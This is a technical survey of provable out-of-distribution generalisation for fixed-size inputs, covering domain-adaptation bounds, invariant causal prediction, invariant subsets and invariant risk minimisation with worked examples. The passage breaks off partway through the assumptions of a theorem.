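# Provable Out-of-Distribution Generalisation for Fixed-Size Inputs: Invariant Risk Minimisation and Its Successors

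## What a guarantee about unseen distributions means

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is the ability of a machine learning model to predict well on data that differ statistically from its training data. Classical learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that training and test examples are independent draws from a single probability distribution. Under that assumption, ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), works. The survey *Towards Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) formulates ERM as minimising (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f is the model, xᵢ is one of n training inputs, yᵢ is its correct label, and ℓ is a loss that measures how far the prediction is from the label. A hospital that buys a model trained on other hospitals' patients cannot assume that its own patients follow the same distribution. Researchers on provable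 OOD generalisation look for conditions under which low error on unseen distributions can still be proved.

### Cows, camels and environments

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard illustration, a thought experiment in which someone trains a neural network to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so the network can reach a low training error by sorting green backgrounds from beige ones. It then fails on a cow on a beach. The animal's shape is an invariant feature because its relation to the label is the same wherever the photograph was taken, while the background is a spurious feature because its relation to the label changes from place to place.

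Real systems fail in much the same way. In 2018, classifiers tested on Terra Incognita, a set of animal photographs from twenty automatic cameras, did very well on images from the sites used in training and poorly on images from new sites. *WildIng* (2026) still uses these images to test geographical shift.

Arjovsky and colleagues' remedy starts from how people collect the data. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and 80% of the cows stand on grass in the first and 90% in the second. The link between cows and grass is strong in both, but its strength varies, which suggests that the link is unreliable. Pooling and shuffling the photographs hides this variation. Machine learning researchers routinely shuffle data in this way. For example, the makers of MNIST, a popular set of handwritten digits, shuffled the work of different writers so that the training and test sets would contain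 similar mixtures. The theory therefore keeps the sources separate and calls each one an environment, or domain. An environment is a probability distribution over inputs and labels, such as one country's photographs or one hospital's patients.

Every input, in training and afterwards, is a vector of d numbers, where d is fixed. For a colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels, d = 30,000. A new environment can change which vectors appear and which labels go with them, but it cannot change d. In *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization*, Ahuja and Mansouri (2024) contrast such "fixed-dimensional inputs" with sequences, which may be longer at test time than any seen in training.

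### Risk in the worst environment

Write Rᵉ(f) for the risk of a predictor f in environment e, that is, its expected loss on examples from e. The OOD risk of f is the largest of these values over every environment that may occur:

R_OOD(f) = max Rᵉ(f), over all e in the allowed set.

The allowed set contains the training environments and usually infinitely many others. A guarantee means that if the training environments and the allowed set satisfy certain conditions, the predictor a given method returns has an OOD risk that is either at most a stated value or the lowest any predictor can reach.

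Some authors average the risk over environments instead of taking the maximum. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026) follows earlier work in treating environments as random draws from a "meta-distribution", so the quantity of interest is the expected risk in a newly drawn environment. In the doctoral thesis *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2019), Arjovsky objects that people can seldom write down what they know about future environments as a probability distribution, and that the resulting integrals are often intractable. Arjovsky also concedes that the maximum has a drawback. One very noisy environment can dominate it, and two predictors that do equally badly there receive the same score even if one is far worse everywhere else.

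The choice affects how much a method can improve on ordinary training (ERM). If test environments come from the same meta-distribution as the training environments, and nothing else is known about them, ERM is asymptotically the best method for average performance. Its worst-case performance can be arbitrarily bad, as a calculation below shows.

### Why every guarantee needs a restriction

If the set of allowed environments is unrestricted, no method can guarantee an OOD risk below one, the worst possible value, on a task with labels 0 and 1. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero et al., 2021) gives a short proof. Whatever classifier f a method returns, some unseen environment assigns every input x the label 1 − f(x), so f is wrong on every example there. More data or more training environments do not help, because the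 adversary chooses the environment after seeing the classifier.

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give a version of the problem that involves no adversary. In their example, the top-left pixel is red in every training photograph of a cat or dog. One rule labels each photograph by the animal it shows. Another does the same but reverses the label whenever the top-left pixel is yellow. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, and a network can represent one almost as easily as the other, yet they disagree on every photograph whose top-left pixel is yellow. Nothing in classical learning theory favours the first rule. Aaronson and colleagues trace the puzzle to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who in 1946 asked why evidence that emeralds are green is not equally evidence that they are "grue", meaning green until some future date and blue afterwards.

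A guarantee therefore has to restrict the test distributions, and the hard part is choosing the restriction. Arjovsky explains why requiring them to be close to the training distribution does little for the cows and camels example. Measured pixel by pixel, images of beaches are far from images of meadows, so the environments of interest fall outside any small neighbourhood of the training distribution. If closeness is instead measured by ratios of probabilities (the family of f-divergences), then for classification losses the predictor with the lowest worst-case error in the neighbourhood is the one with the lowest training error, so the assumption gives no method an advantage over ERM.

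Restricting the structure that environments share is more useful. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) studies predictors that output a set of possible labels. It reports negative learnability results for arbitrary domains, and a positive one for linear predictors when all domains share a Gaussian form and training includes enough domains.

### The older bound, for a target that can be sampled

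Before the work on many environments, the theory of domain adaptation dealt with two, a source that supplies labelled training data and a target where the classifier will be used. Much of this work assumes covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of the label given the input stays the same. The cow photographs satisfy this assumption if the whole photograph determines what the animal is. The distribution of the label given the entire image is then the same in every country, even though its distribution given only the *background* changes.

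Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known bound. Let H be the class of classifiers from which training picks one, h. Then, leaving out a term for sampling error,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ.

Training minimises the source error. The divergence d compares the two input distributions only by the probability they give to sets of inputs on which two classifiers in H disagree. The largest difference in this probability between source and target, over all pairs of classifiers, is ½d. The best joint predictor, h*, is the classifier in H with the smallest sum of source error and target error, and the last term, λ, is that sum.

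The proof starts on the target, where the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most ½d. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of h is therefore at most the source error of h plus ½d plus λ, where λ is the sum of the source and target errors of h*.

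Both added terms depend on the target. Ben-David and colleagues estimate d from unlabelled examples by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and calculating the divergence from its error. For a spam filter, the new user's unsorted mail can supply the target examples. Estimating λ would require labelled target examples, which are usually unavailable, so users of the bound have to assume that λ is small. In OOD generalisation, the target is unknown during training, so neither term can be estimated.

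Even with target data, the bound can be uninformative. If H contains classifiers that respond to the top-left pixel, and that pixel is always red in the source and always yellow in the target, the divergence takes its maximum value and the bound permits an error of one. Aaronson and colleagues point out that nobody expects a practical system to fail in this case.

The term λ can have the same effect even when everything measurable looks perfect. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½, and target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1½. A classifier that outputs 1 between −½ and 1½ is right everywhere. Suppose a representation, a function that turns the input into features for the final predictor, shifts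 both groups onto the interval from 0 to 1. The two feature distributions then coincide exactly, so the divergence is zero, and a predictor with zero source error still exists. But the two groups now have opposite labels at every point, so every predictor is wrong in exactly one domain at each point. Therefore λ = 1, and a predictor with zero source error has a target error of 1. Many adaptation methods train networks to match feature distributions in this way.

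Assuming covariate shift does not solve the problem. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) place closely spaced points on a line, with the odd ones in the source labelled 0 and the even ones in the target labelled 1. No input occurs in both domains, so covariate shift holds trivially. The divergence for simple threshold classifiers shrinks with the spacing, but the target error approaches one. The general theorems show that, for any algorithm given labelled source data and unlabelled target data, covariate shift is not enough when combined with only a small divergence or only a small λ. The proof reuses the adversary argument, with two labelling rules that agree on the source and disagree everywhere on the target. A small divergence and a small λ are enough together, even without covariate shift.

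Aaronson and colleagues offer a weaker requirement than a small divergence. The source and target need to match only on the features that the true rule or the learned classifier uses, and may differ arbitrarily on the rest. The guarantee therefore does not cover a classifier that uses the red pixel if that pixel changes between source and target. To reduce this risk, they prefer classifiers that use few features. The methods in the rest of this subject mostly use differences between environments to decide which features to drop.

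### Structural equations, interventions and support

To say which differences are allowed, most authors write down how the data arise. A structural equation model is a set of equations, each stating how one variable comes from its causes and noise. Arjovsky's thesis uses this one, in which each noise term is an independent Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1:

- X₁ ← noise
- Y ← X₁ + noise
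- X₂ ← βY + noise

The task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂, where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. An intervention changes one equation and leaves the others unchanged. Each environment has its own β, which can be any real number. The two training environments have β = 10 and β = 20.

Predicting Y from X₁ alone gives an expected squared error of 1 in every environment, which is the variance of the noise in Y. ERM, here least squares on the pooled training data, puts a weight of about 0.18 on X₁ and 0.05 on X₂, which lowers the average training error to about 0.18. In an environment with β = −200, the same weights give an error of about 277, and the error grows without limit as β falls further. Among linear predictors, only those that put no weight on X₂ have a finite OOD risk. Minimising the larger of the two training risks instead of their average does not help either. Arjovsky shows that, under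 mild conditions, this amounts to minimising some weighted average of the two risks, and every such average is lowest for a predictor that uses X₂.

The covariate shift assumption fails in this model because the relation between the full input and the label changes with β. The best weights for predicting Y from X₁ and X₂ together are 1/(β² + 1) and β/(β² + 1). The relation between X₁ alone and Y is the same for every β, and invariance methods look for a part or function of the input whose relation to the label is stable in this way.

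The support of a distribution is the set of values to which it gives positive probability or density. Gaussian noise has positive density everywhere, so in this model every test input lies in the training support, whatever β is, yet ERM still fails. But if no training photograph shows a cow on sand, a photograph of a cow on a beach lies outside the training support.

There are two kinds of guarantee, depending on whether the test support lies inside the training support. If it does, and covariate shift holds, the training distribution determines the right answer for every possible test input. If test inputs fall outside the training support, only an assumption about the form of the function can determine the answer. For example, a function's values between 0 and 1 determine its value at 100 if we assume it is linear, but not if it could be any curve. Ahuja and Mansouri place most of the literature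 up to 2021, including invariant risk minimisation, in the first group, and date the theory of support mismatch to after that. This division is a little too neat, because the 2019 guarantee for linear regression, as Ahuja and colleagues describe it, does not restrict the support of the features, though they prove that some overlap is necessary for linear classification.

### What infinite data leaves out

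Most of these theorems also assume infinite data from each training environment, which is equivalent to giving the learner the exact training distributions. The number of environments is still finite and often small. Ahuja and Mansouri defend the infinite-data assumption by arguing that it separates the errors an ideal learner would make on a new distribution from the errors any learner makes because its sample is small.

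The drawback of the infinite-data convention is that it removes the failure in the standard cow example. Arjovsky notes that shape predicts "cow" perfectly, while a green background does so only about 90% of the time. With infinite data from a single environment that includes some cows on sand, ERM would therefore choose shape. Networks pick up the background when samples are finite and the model has more parameters than examples.

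A condition on support also guarantees less with a finite sample than with an infinite one. In the example of odd and even points, giving every missing point a tiny probability in the source makes the two supports coincide, but Ben-David, Luu and colleagues remark that this does not change the outcome. An infinite sample would contain those rare points and so determine their labels, but a finite sample will probably miss them. The convention also leaves open how many environments a learner must sample, which Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) treat as a separate question in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*

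## Invariant subsets of measured variables, 2015–2018

Invariant risk minimisation grew out of work on tables of measured quantities, such as the activity of each gene in a yeast cell. Each input is a vector of p variables, each meaningful on its own. The aim is to find a subset of these variables whose relation to the label Y is the same in every environment. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) looked for such subsets in order to discover causes. The guarantee about prediction in unseen environments followed in 2018.

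### Testing every subset

Suppose Y is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise. An intervention on any variable other than Y does not change the equation for Y, so the distribution of Y given its direct causes stays the same. The direct causes therefore form an invariant subset, provided that nobody intervenes on Y and no unmeasured variable influences both Y and its causes. Other subsets may be invariant too, but a subset that omits a direct cause or includes an effect of Y often is not.

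The method of Peters and colleagues, invariant causal prediction, works backwards from this fact. One version has these steps:

1. For every subset S of the p variables, including the empty one, regress Y on S using the pooled data, and compute the residuals (the differences between the actual and predicted values of Y).
2. Test whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in every environment. Reject S if the test finds a difference at significance level α, for example 5%.
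3. Return the variables that belong to every subset that survives.

In the model from Arjovsky's thesis, X₁ causes Y, Y causes X₂, and the strength β of the second link is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. With enough data, the test rejects {X₂} and {X₁, X₂}, because the best regression weights depend on β. It accepts {X₁}, but it also accepts the empty set, because Y has mean 0 and variance 2 in both environments. The two accepted sets have no member in common, so the method identifies no causes. If the standard deviation of X₁ were also doubled in the second environment, the variance of Y there would rise to 5, the test would reject the empty set, and the method would return {X₁}.

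With probability at least 1 − α, every variable in the output is a direct cause of Y. The test wrongly rejects S*, the true set of direct causes, with probability at most α. When it accepts S*, the output is a subset of S*, because the output is the intersection of all accepted sets. The guarantee depends only on the test of S*, so running 2ᵖ tests does not weaken it. The researcher does not need to know which variables changed between environments, or how.

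This guarantee limits only false discoveries, and an empty output satisfies it. With a single environment, the output is empty unless the test errs, because the empty set is trivially invariant. With infinite data, adding environments can enlarge the output but never shrink it.

For linear models with Gaussian noise and no unmeasured variables, Peters and colleagues also prove that certain interventions guarantee that the output contains all the causes. It is enough to intervene separately on each variable other than Y, either by fixing it at a value other than its usual mean or by changing the size of its noise. Two environments are enough if the second randomly rescales the noise in all variables except Y at once. A single intervention can also be enough if it is on a cause of Y that every other cause influences directly, unless the coefficients happen to cancel.

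Cancellation is also why the fixed value must differ from the mean. Let A be noise, B = −A + noise, and Y = A + B + noise. The two routes from A to Y cancel, so Y is B's noise plus its own. Fixing A at its mean, 0, leaves Y unchanged. Fixing B at 0 replaces B's noise in Y with A's, and if the two have the same distribution, the distribution of Y stays the same. The empty set then passes the test, and the method finds neither cause.

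The number of subsets doubles with each extra variable, reaching about a billion at 30 variables. The search can stop early if the empty set passes or if the accepted sets no longer share a variable, but either way the output is empty. To get a useful answer from many variables, a researcher has to cap the number of causes in advance or preselect variables with a faster method. If the preselection misses a cause with probability at most α, the guarantee weakens to 1 − 2α.

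### From causes to a worst-case guarantee

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, use invariant subsets for prediction. They make three assumptions:

- **A1:** for some subset S* of the variables, the distribution of Y given those variables is the same in all training environments.
- **A1′:** the same holds in the test environment.
- **A2:** the relation is linear. Y is a weighted sum of the variables in S* plus noise, and the noise is independent of those variables and has the same distribution in every environment.

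Here S* can be any invariant subset, whether or not its members cause Y. If S* contains all the variables, A1′ is ordinary covariate shift.

The predictor is the regression of Y on S*, fitted to the pooled training data, with zero weight on all other variables. By Theorem 1, no other linear predictor has a smaller maximum expected squared error over the test distributions that satisfy A1′ and a technical condition on densities. A non-linear version drops A2 and replaces the regression with the expected value of Y given the variables in S*. This predictor is at least as good, in the worst case, as any continuous function of all the variables.

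The proof constructs test distributions on which the variables outside S* are useless. Take any predictor f and any test distribution Q that satisfies A1′. Let P be a distribution in which Y and the variables in S* have the same joint distribution as under Q, but the remaining variables are independent of them. P also satisfies A1′. Under P the remaining variables carry no information about Y, so f cannot do better than the invariant predictor, which is the expected value of Y given S*. The invariant predictor ignores the remaining variables, so its error is the same under P as under Q. Therefore, f's error under P is at least as large as the invariant predictor's error under Q. Since such a P exists for every Q, f's worst-case error is at least as large as the invariant predictor's.

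A1 can be tested on training data, but A1′ cannot, because it concerns an unseen environment. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call A1′ a strong assumption and doubt that anyone can prove anything of interest about unseen environments without one like it. Suppose β had been 10 in both of Arjovsky's training environments. The pair {X₁, X₂} would then pass every test and predict Y with an error of about 0.01, compared with 1 for X₁ alone. In a new environment with β = −200, the pair's error would be about 865. In simulations by Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, their algorithm kept non-causal variables in most runs when the training environments contained no interventions on those variables.

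Because A2 makes the relation linear, the test inputs may also lie outside the training support.

### When ignoring a variable pays on average

A worst-case guarantee is a weak reason to discard a useful variable if the worst case never happens. Proposition 2 therefore compares average errors. Y again depends on the variables in S*, with noise of variance σ², and another variable, Z, equals γY plus noise. Only γ differs between environments, and each environment's value is drawn from a distribution with mean zero. The invariant predictor has error σ² in every environment. Regression on all the variables has an average error of at least σ² over new environments, because its weight on Z reflects the average γ in training, which doesn't help predict γ in a new environment.

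Rojas-Carulla and colleagues illustrate the result with two training environments and 10,000 simulated runs, drawing γ and the variances at random in each. The pooled regression had systematically higher error, and both the error and its spread became large as the variance of γ grew. The two methods coincided as that variance approached zero, because Z then carried no information about Y in any environment. The simulation computes its errors from the formula in the proof, so it shows the size of the effect but does not independently test the proposition.

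If γ has a non-zero mean, the invariant predictor is guaranteed to outperform the pooled predictor only when the variance of γ exceeds a threshold that depends on the mean. Below that threshold, Z can be reliable enough that ignoring it reduces accuracy. The proposition is consistent with the rule that ERM is asymptotically best on average when all environments come from one meta-distribution. When γ has zero mean, its average approaches zero as the number of training environments grows, so the pooled weight on Z also approaches zero and the two predictors become the same.

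The results on real data are consistent with this. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues used measurements of 6,170 yeast genes, with 160 samples from undisturbed cells and 1,479 from cells in which experimenters had deleted one gene. In each problem, they predicted one gene's activity from that of other genes and tested on a held-out deletion of one of the predictors. In 39 problems the deleted gene was a cause of the target, and ordinary pooling did well. In 269 problems the deleted gene was correlated with the target but not a cause, and the invariant subset led to fewer severe errors. On school data, whose environments probably differ little, the method did about as well as pooling.

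### Which invariant subset to use

Several subsets are often invariant at once, as {X₁} and the empty set are in Arjovsky's model. Invariant causal prediction takes their intersection, which avoids false causes but makes for poor prediction. If all environments are identical, it returns the empty set, and the only prediction left is the mean of Y. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues instead choose the accepted subset with the lowest error on held-out training data. In Arjovsky's model they choose {X₁}, which has an error of 1, compared with 2 for the empty set. With identical environments, they usually choose the full set of variables.

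Theorem 1 does not justify this choice because, as Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) point out in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, the family of test distributions in the theorem depends on the subset. Regression on X₁ is optimal over all distributions that preserve the relation between X₁ and Y, while predicting the mean is optimal over all distributions that preserve the distribution of Y. Since these families differ, the two results do not help in choosing between the predictors. To compare subsets, one has to fix the set of possible environments first.

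Kühne and colleagues fix it by naming the variables that someone can manipulate. In their game, a leader publishes a prediction rule and a follower responds by changing some of the inputs. In US credit scoring, for example, "credit repair" companies charge a fee to add applicants as authorised users of a stranger's well-kept account, which improves the applicants' credit records but not their repayment behaviour.

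The direct causes of Y are a safe choice of predictors here, but not the best one. If we add to Arjovsky's model a variable X₃ = Y + noise, whose equation nobody can change, predicting from X₁ alone still gives an error of 1. Predicting from X₁ and X₃ gives ½ in every environment, because X₃ carries information about the noise in Y. In 2021, Pfister and co-authors defined the *stable blanket*, which includes variables like X₃. It contains the direct causes of Y, the direct effects of Y that nobody can manipulate either directly or through another effect of Y, and the other direct causes of those effects. Kühne and colleagues prove that predicting from the stable blanket never gives a higher error than predicting from the direct causes, in any environment.

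The causal graph determines whether any other predictor has a better worst case. In *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2023, first posted in 2021), Liu, Zheng and colleagues divide the variables into stable ones, whose equations never change, and mutable ones. Their predictors can use stable variables downstream of mutable ones by calculating what Y would be if someone had set the mutable variables from outside. They prove that using all the stable variables is optimal if Y has no direct effect on any variable downstream of its own mutable effects. Kühne and colleagues prove that the stable blanket has the lowest worst-case error of all predictors under almost the same condition, provided that interventions can turn the manipulable effects of Y into pure noise.

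When the condition fails, the stable blanket can exclude a variable that would lower the worst-case error. Let Y be a fair coin toss and X₂ a switch that the follower controls. X₁ is an exact copy of Y when the switch is off, and a copy with a 10% chance of error when it is on. The stable blanket excludes X₁ because it lies downstream of the switch. This leaves the blanket empty, so the best prediction is a constant ½, with an expected squared error of 0.25. A predictor that uses both X₁ and X₂ can keep that error at or below 0.09, whatever the follower does.

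Another example by Kühne and colleagues shows that using everything stable can also be too risky. Y is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the switch X₂ is off, X₁ is a coin toss between 0 and 1. If the switch is on, X₁ is 0 when Y = −1 and 1 otherwise. One predictor always outputs 0, the mean of Y, and its error is 2/3 in every environment. The other treats the switch as if someone had set it without regard to Y. It outputs 0 when the switch is off, and when the switch is on, it outputs −1 if X₁ = 0 and ½ if X₁ = 1.

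In the training environment, the switch is usually on when Y is −1 or 1 and usually off when Y is 0, and the second predictor has an error of 1/4. In 2019, Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria proposed selecting the candidate with the lowest error on held-out training data, and this rule selects the second predictor. If the switch is on exactly when Y = 0 after deployment, the predictor outputs ½ when Y is 0, and 0 when Y is −1 or 1. Its error is then (1 + ¼ + 1)/3 = 3/4, which is worse than the constant predictor's 2/3.

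Training error can rank the candidates in the wrong order, so Liu and colleagues estimate the worst-case error. For each subset of the stable variables, they train a neural network to maximise the prediction error by setting the mutable variables as a function of their causes. They prove that some function of this kind always attains the worst case. They then keep the subset with the smallest worst-case error.

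The method was tested on patients with Alzheimer's disease, predicting a score of daily functioning mainly from brain measurements. Seven age groups served as environments, four for training and three for testing. The 25 stable variables have about 34 million subsets, but many provably share the same worst case, so only 25,307 classes of subsets had to be searched. The search took 42 hours instead of an estimated 6.4 years. Its largest error in any test group was 0.890, against 1.069 for the 2019 rule, 1.165 for the method of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 1.176 for invariant causal prediction and 1.399 for ordinary training. This is modest evidence, since the experiment had only three repetitions and the smallest age group had 27 patients. The time saved also depends on the graph, because the number of classes grows polynomially only when most variables lie on a few chains.

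Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler and co-authors published in 2021, does not require choosing among subsets. It minimises the worst-case error over shifts of limited size, and its solution lies between the ordinary least squares solution and the causal one. Its largest error in the Alzheimer's test was 1.138.

### Pixels and combinations of variables

All these methods need measured variables that each mean something on their own. The pixels of a photograph do not meet this requirement, because a cow can stand anywhere in the frame and the same pixel can show hide in one picture and grass in the next. No fixed subset of pixels therefore captures the cow's shape. An image with 30,000 numbers also has too many subsets to search.

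The models were also mostly linear. Peters and colleagues present their main results for linear Gaussian models. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues use linear regression in their algorithm and experiments, although Theorem 1 has a non-linear version.

Even when the measured variables are meaningful, the invariant quantity may be a combination of them. Suppose one sensor records Y plus a drift plus noise, and a second records only the drift plus noise. The drift differs between environments, while Y and both noise terms have variance 1. No invariant subset of the two readings predicts Y better than a constant, whose error is 1. Subtracting the second reading from the first removes the drift, and a prediction based on the difference has an error of 2/3 in every training environment. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues expected such invariant functions to exist, and invariant risk minimisation was designed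 to learn them from data.

Such functions need a stronger assumption about the test environment than subsets do. Kühne and colleagues extend their example with an environment in which the first reading becomes noise unrelated to Y. The drift no longer cancels, and the learned combination's error rises above 1, while the constant's error remains exactly 1.

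## Invariant risk minimisation, 2019

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) searches over functions of the input instead of subsets of variables. The main example by Arjovsky and colleagues resembles the one in Arjovsky's thesis, except that the training environments differ in how noisy the variables are:

- X₁ ← noise with variance σ²
- Y ← X₁ + noise with variance σ²
- X₂ ← Y + noise with variance 1

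The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂. A new environment may replace the equations for X₁ and X₂ with anything, for instance by fixing X₂ at one million. It may also change the variance of the noise in Y, but only within a finite range.

### The one stable regression

Least squares gives these coefficients in the two training environments:

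| Variables used | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ alone | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ together | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

The coefficient in the regression on X₂ alone is σ²/(σ² + ½). In the regression on both variables, the coefficients on X₁ and X₂ are 1/(σ² + 1) and σ²/(σ² + 1). Only the regression on X₁ alone does not depend on σ². Predicting Y = X₁ is also the only linear rule with a finite OOD risk. A rule that gives X₂ any weight has unlimited error once X₂ can take any value. In training, however, the regression on X₁ has squared errors of 10 and 20, compared with 0.91 and 0.95 for the regression on both variables.

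ERM does not learn this rule. On the pooled data it gives X₁ a weight of about 0.06 and X₂ a weight of about 0.94, so if X₂ is fixed at one million, it predicts that Y is roughly 940,000.

Robust training, which minimises the largest training risk, again amounts to minimising some weighted average of the risks. Here any such average has the same solution as a single environment with σ² between 10 and 20, so the weight on X₂ lies between 0.909 and 0.952. Some versions subtract a baseline from each environment's risk to stop noisy environments from dominating. This changes how the environments are weighted, but the weight on X₂ stays within that range.

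Matching feature distributions fails for a different reason. It looks for features with the same distribution in every environment, but the variance of X₁ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. In fact, every linear combination of X₁ and X₂ changes its variance, apart from the one that is always zero, so matching leaves nothing to predict with. The same problem arises in classification when the labels change frequency. Suppose half the labels are 1 in training and nine-tenths are 1 in the new environment. A classifier that is perfect in training but has to output 1 equally often in both environments can be right on at most 60% of the new examples. (Arjovsky and colleagues give the limit as 20%, which seems to be a slip.)

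Invariant causal prediction also fails here, because it requires the residuals to have the same variance in every environment. The residual of the X₁ regression is the noise in Y, whose variance doubles between the environments. With enough data, the test rejects every subset, including {X₁}. IRM therefore uses a weaker form of invariance, which requires the best prediction to be the same in every environment but lets the size of the errors around it vary.

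### Invariant predictors

Let Φ be a representation and w the final predictor that acts on its features. Arjovsky and colleagues call w "the classifier" even in regression. The combination w∘Φ is an invariant predictor across a set of environments if the same w is optimal on top of Φ in all of them:

w minimises Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every environment e in the set.

For squared error and cross-entropy, the best prediction from the features is the expected value of Y given those features. The definition is therefore equivalent to a statement about expectations. For every feature value h that two environments e and e′ share,

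E[Yᵉ | Φ(Xᵉ) = h] = E[Yᵉ′ | Φ(Xᵉ′) = h].

If Φ returns X₁, both sides equal h. If Φ returns X₂, they equal 0.952h and 0.976h, so no single w is optimal in both environments. Φ can also return a combination, such as the difference between the two sensor readings in the drift example, or the output of a neural network.

The condition applies only to feature values that the two environments share, so it holds trivially if they have none in common. In that case, w can follow one rule on one environment's features and another rule on the other's. Arjovsky notes that requiring w to be linear avoids this, since one can compare two straight lines even if each was fitted on a different range. The expected label must then actually be linear in the features.

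### The objective

Invariance alone is not enough, since predicting 0 for every input is also invariant in the three-variable example. IRM therefore looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest training error:

minimise Σ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, summing over the training environments,

subject to: w minimises Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) over all w̄, for every training environment e.

This is a two-level optimisation problem. Each constraint contains its own minimisation, so every change to Φ would require finding the best classifier in each environment again. That is impractical for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues derived IRMv1, a version that needs less computation.

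### From the constraint to a gradient penalty

A penalty replaces the constraint that w be optimal in every environment. The loss for each environment e gains a term λ·D(w, Φ, e), where D measures how far w is from optimal in e and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The obvious choice for D, the squared distance between w and the best classifier for environment e, can lead a learner away from the right answer. For linear least squares, the best classifier is E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹E[ΦY], where Φ is the vector of features. If the representation returns X₁ and c·X₂, with w = (1, 0), the penalty is 0 at the ideal value, c = 0. But when c is tiny and not 0, the best classifier needs an enormous weight to undo the shrinking of X₂. In the environment with σ² = 10, the penalty is over 8,000 at c = 0.01 and only about 1.7 at c = 1, so a learner that follows the slope of the penalty moves c away from 0.

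The penalty can be built from the normal equations, E[ΦΦᵀ]w = E[ΦY], which the best linear classifier satisfies. The squared length of the difference between the two sides needs no matrix inverse and is zero exactly when w is optimal. In the same example, this penalty is 100c² in one environment and 400c² in the other, so it is smooth and has its minimum at c = 0.

Multiplying the features by a small number and dividing the classifier w by the same number shrinks the penalty towards zero without changing any prediction. To prevent this, Arjovsky and colleagues fix w and train only Φ. This loses no generality, because any invertible change to w can be made in Φ instead.

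Even a single number, w = 1, is enough for linear models. Let v be the vector of weights that the whole predictor puts on the inputs. Theorem 4 says that, for convex differentiable risks, v is an invariant predictor for some linear Φ and w if and only if v·∇Rᵉ(v) = 0 in every environment. In the three-variable example, with weight a on X₁ and b on X₂, this condition becomes

σ²(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0.

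The invariance condition can hold for both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only if b = 0 and a is 0 or 1. So only two linear predictors are invariant, the constant 0 and X₁. Their summed training errors are 60 and 30 respectively, so the IRM solution is X₁.

**Write the penalty as a gradient.** For squared error and w = 1, the normal-equation penalty is, up to a constant factor, the squared derivative of the risk with respect to w. This form also works for other convex losses, such as cross-entropy, and gives IRMv1:

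minimise Σ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

Φ is now the entire predictor, and the penalty is positive if multiplying all its outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the risk in any environment. At the pooled regression in the example, the derivative of the risk with respect to this multiplier is about +0.59 for σ² = 10 and −0.59 for σ² = 20. Slightly smaller predictions would therefore reduce the risk in the first environment, and slightly larger ones would reduce it in the second. At the rule Y = X₁, both derivatives are zero.

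During training, each gradient is a noisy estimate from a random batch of examples, so its square is too large on average. IRMv1 instead multiplies the gradients from two separate batches, which gives the correct squared gradient on average.

The penalty only approximates the constraint. In the example, the pooled regression scores better than the invariant rule unless λ exceeds about 41. The best solution approaches the invariant rule slowly as λ grows. At λ = 100,000 it gives X₂ a weight of about 0.055, so setting X₂ to one million shifts the prediction by about 55,000. The OOD risk is therefore infinite for every finite λ. The optimisation problem is also non-convex, so the result can depend on where training starts.

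A more serious worry is that IRMv1 tests only whether rescaling the output helps, while the definition of invariance allows any classifier. A Φ that always outputs 0 passes the test even if the average label differs between environments, though the ordinary training loss usually rules it out. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether the two terms together rule out all other non-invariant predictors. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) settled the question with a two-bit version of Colored MNIST, the image test described below.

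### From training environments to all environments

Arjovsky's thesis divides the OOD guarantee into two parts. The first is an easy bound on the risk. Suppose the loss never exceeds C, the expected training loss is at most δ for every feature value, and the distribution of the label given the features differs by at most η in total variation distance between any two allowed environments. Then the risk in every allowed environment is at most δ + Cη. The second part, showing that a predictor invariant across the *training* environments stays invariant across all the others, is hard.

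Theorem 9 in the 2019 paper shows this for linear models with infinite data. It assumes the following:

- The label is Y = γ·Z₁ + ε, where Z₁ is a vector of invariant features that nobody observes directly, and γ is the same in every environment.
- The noise ε has mean zero and is independent of Z₁ in every environment.
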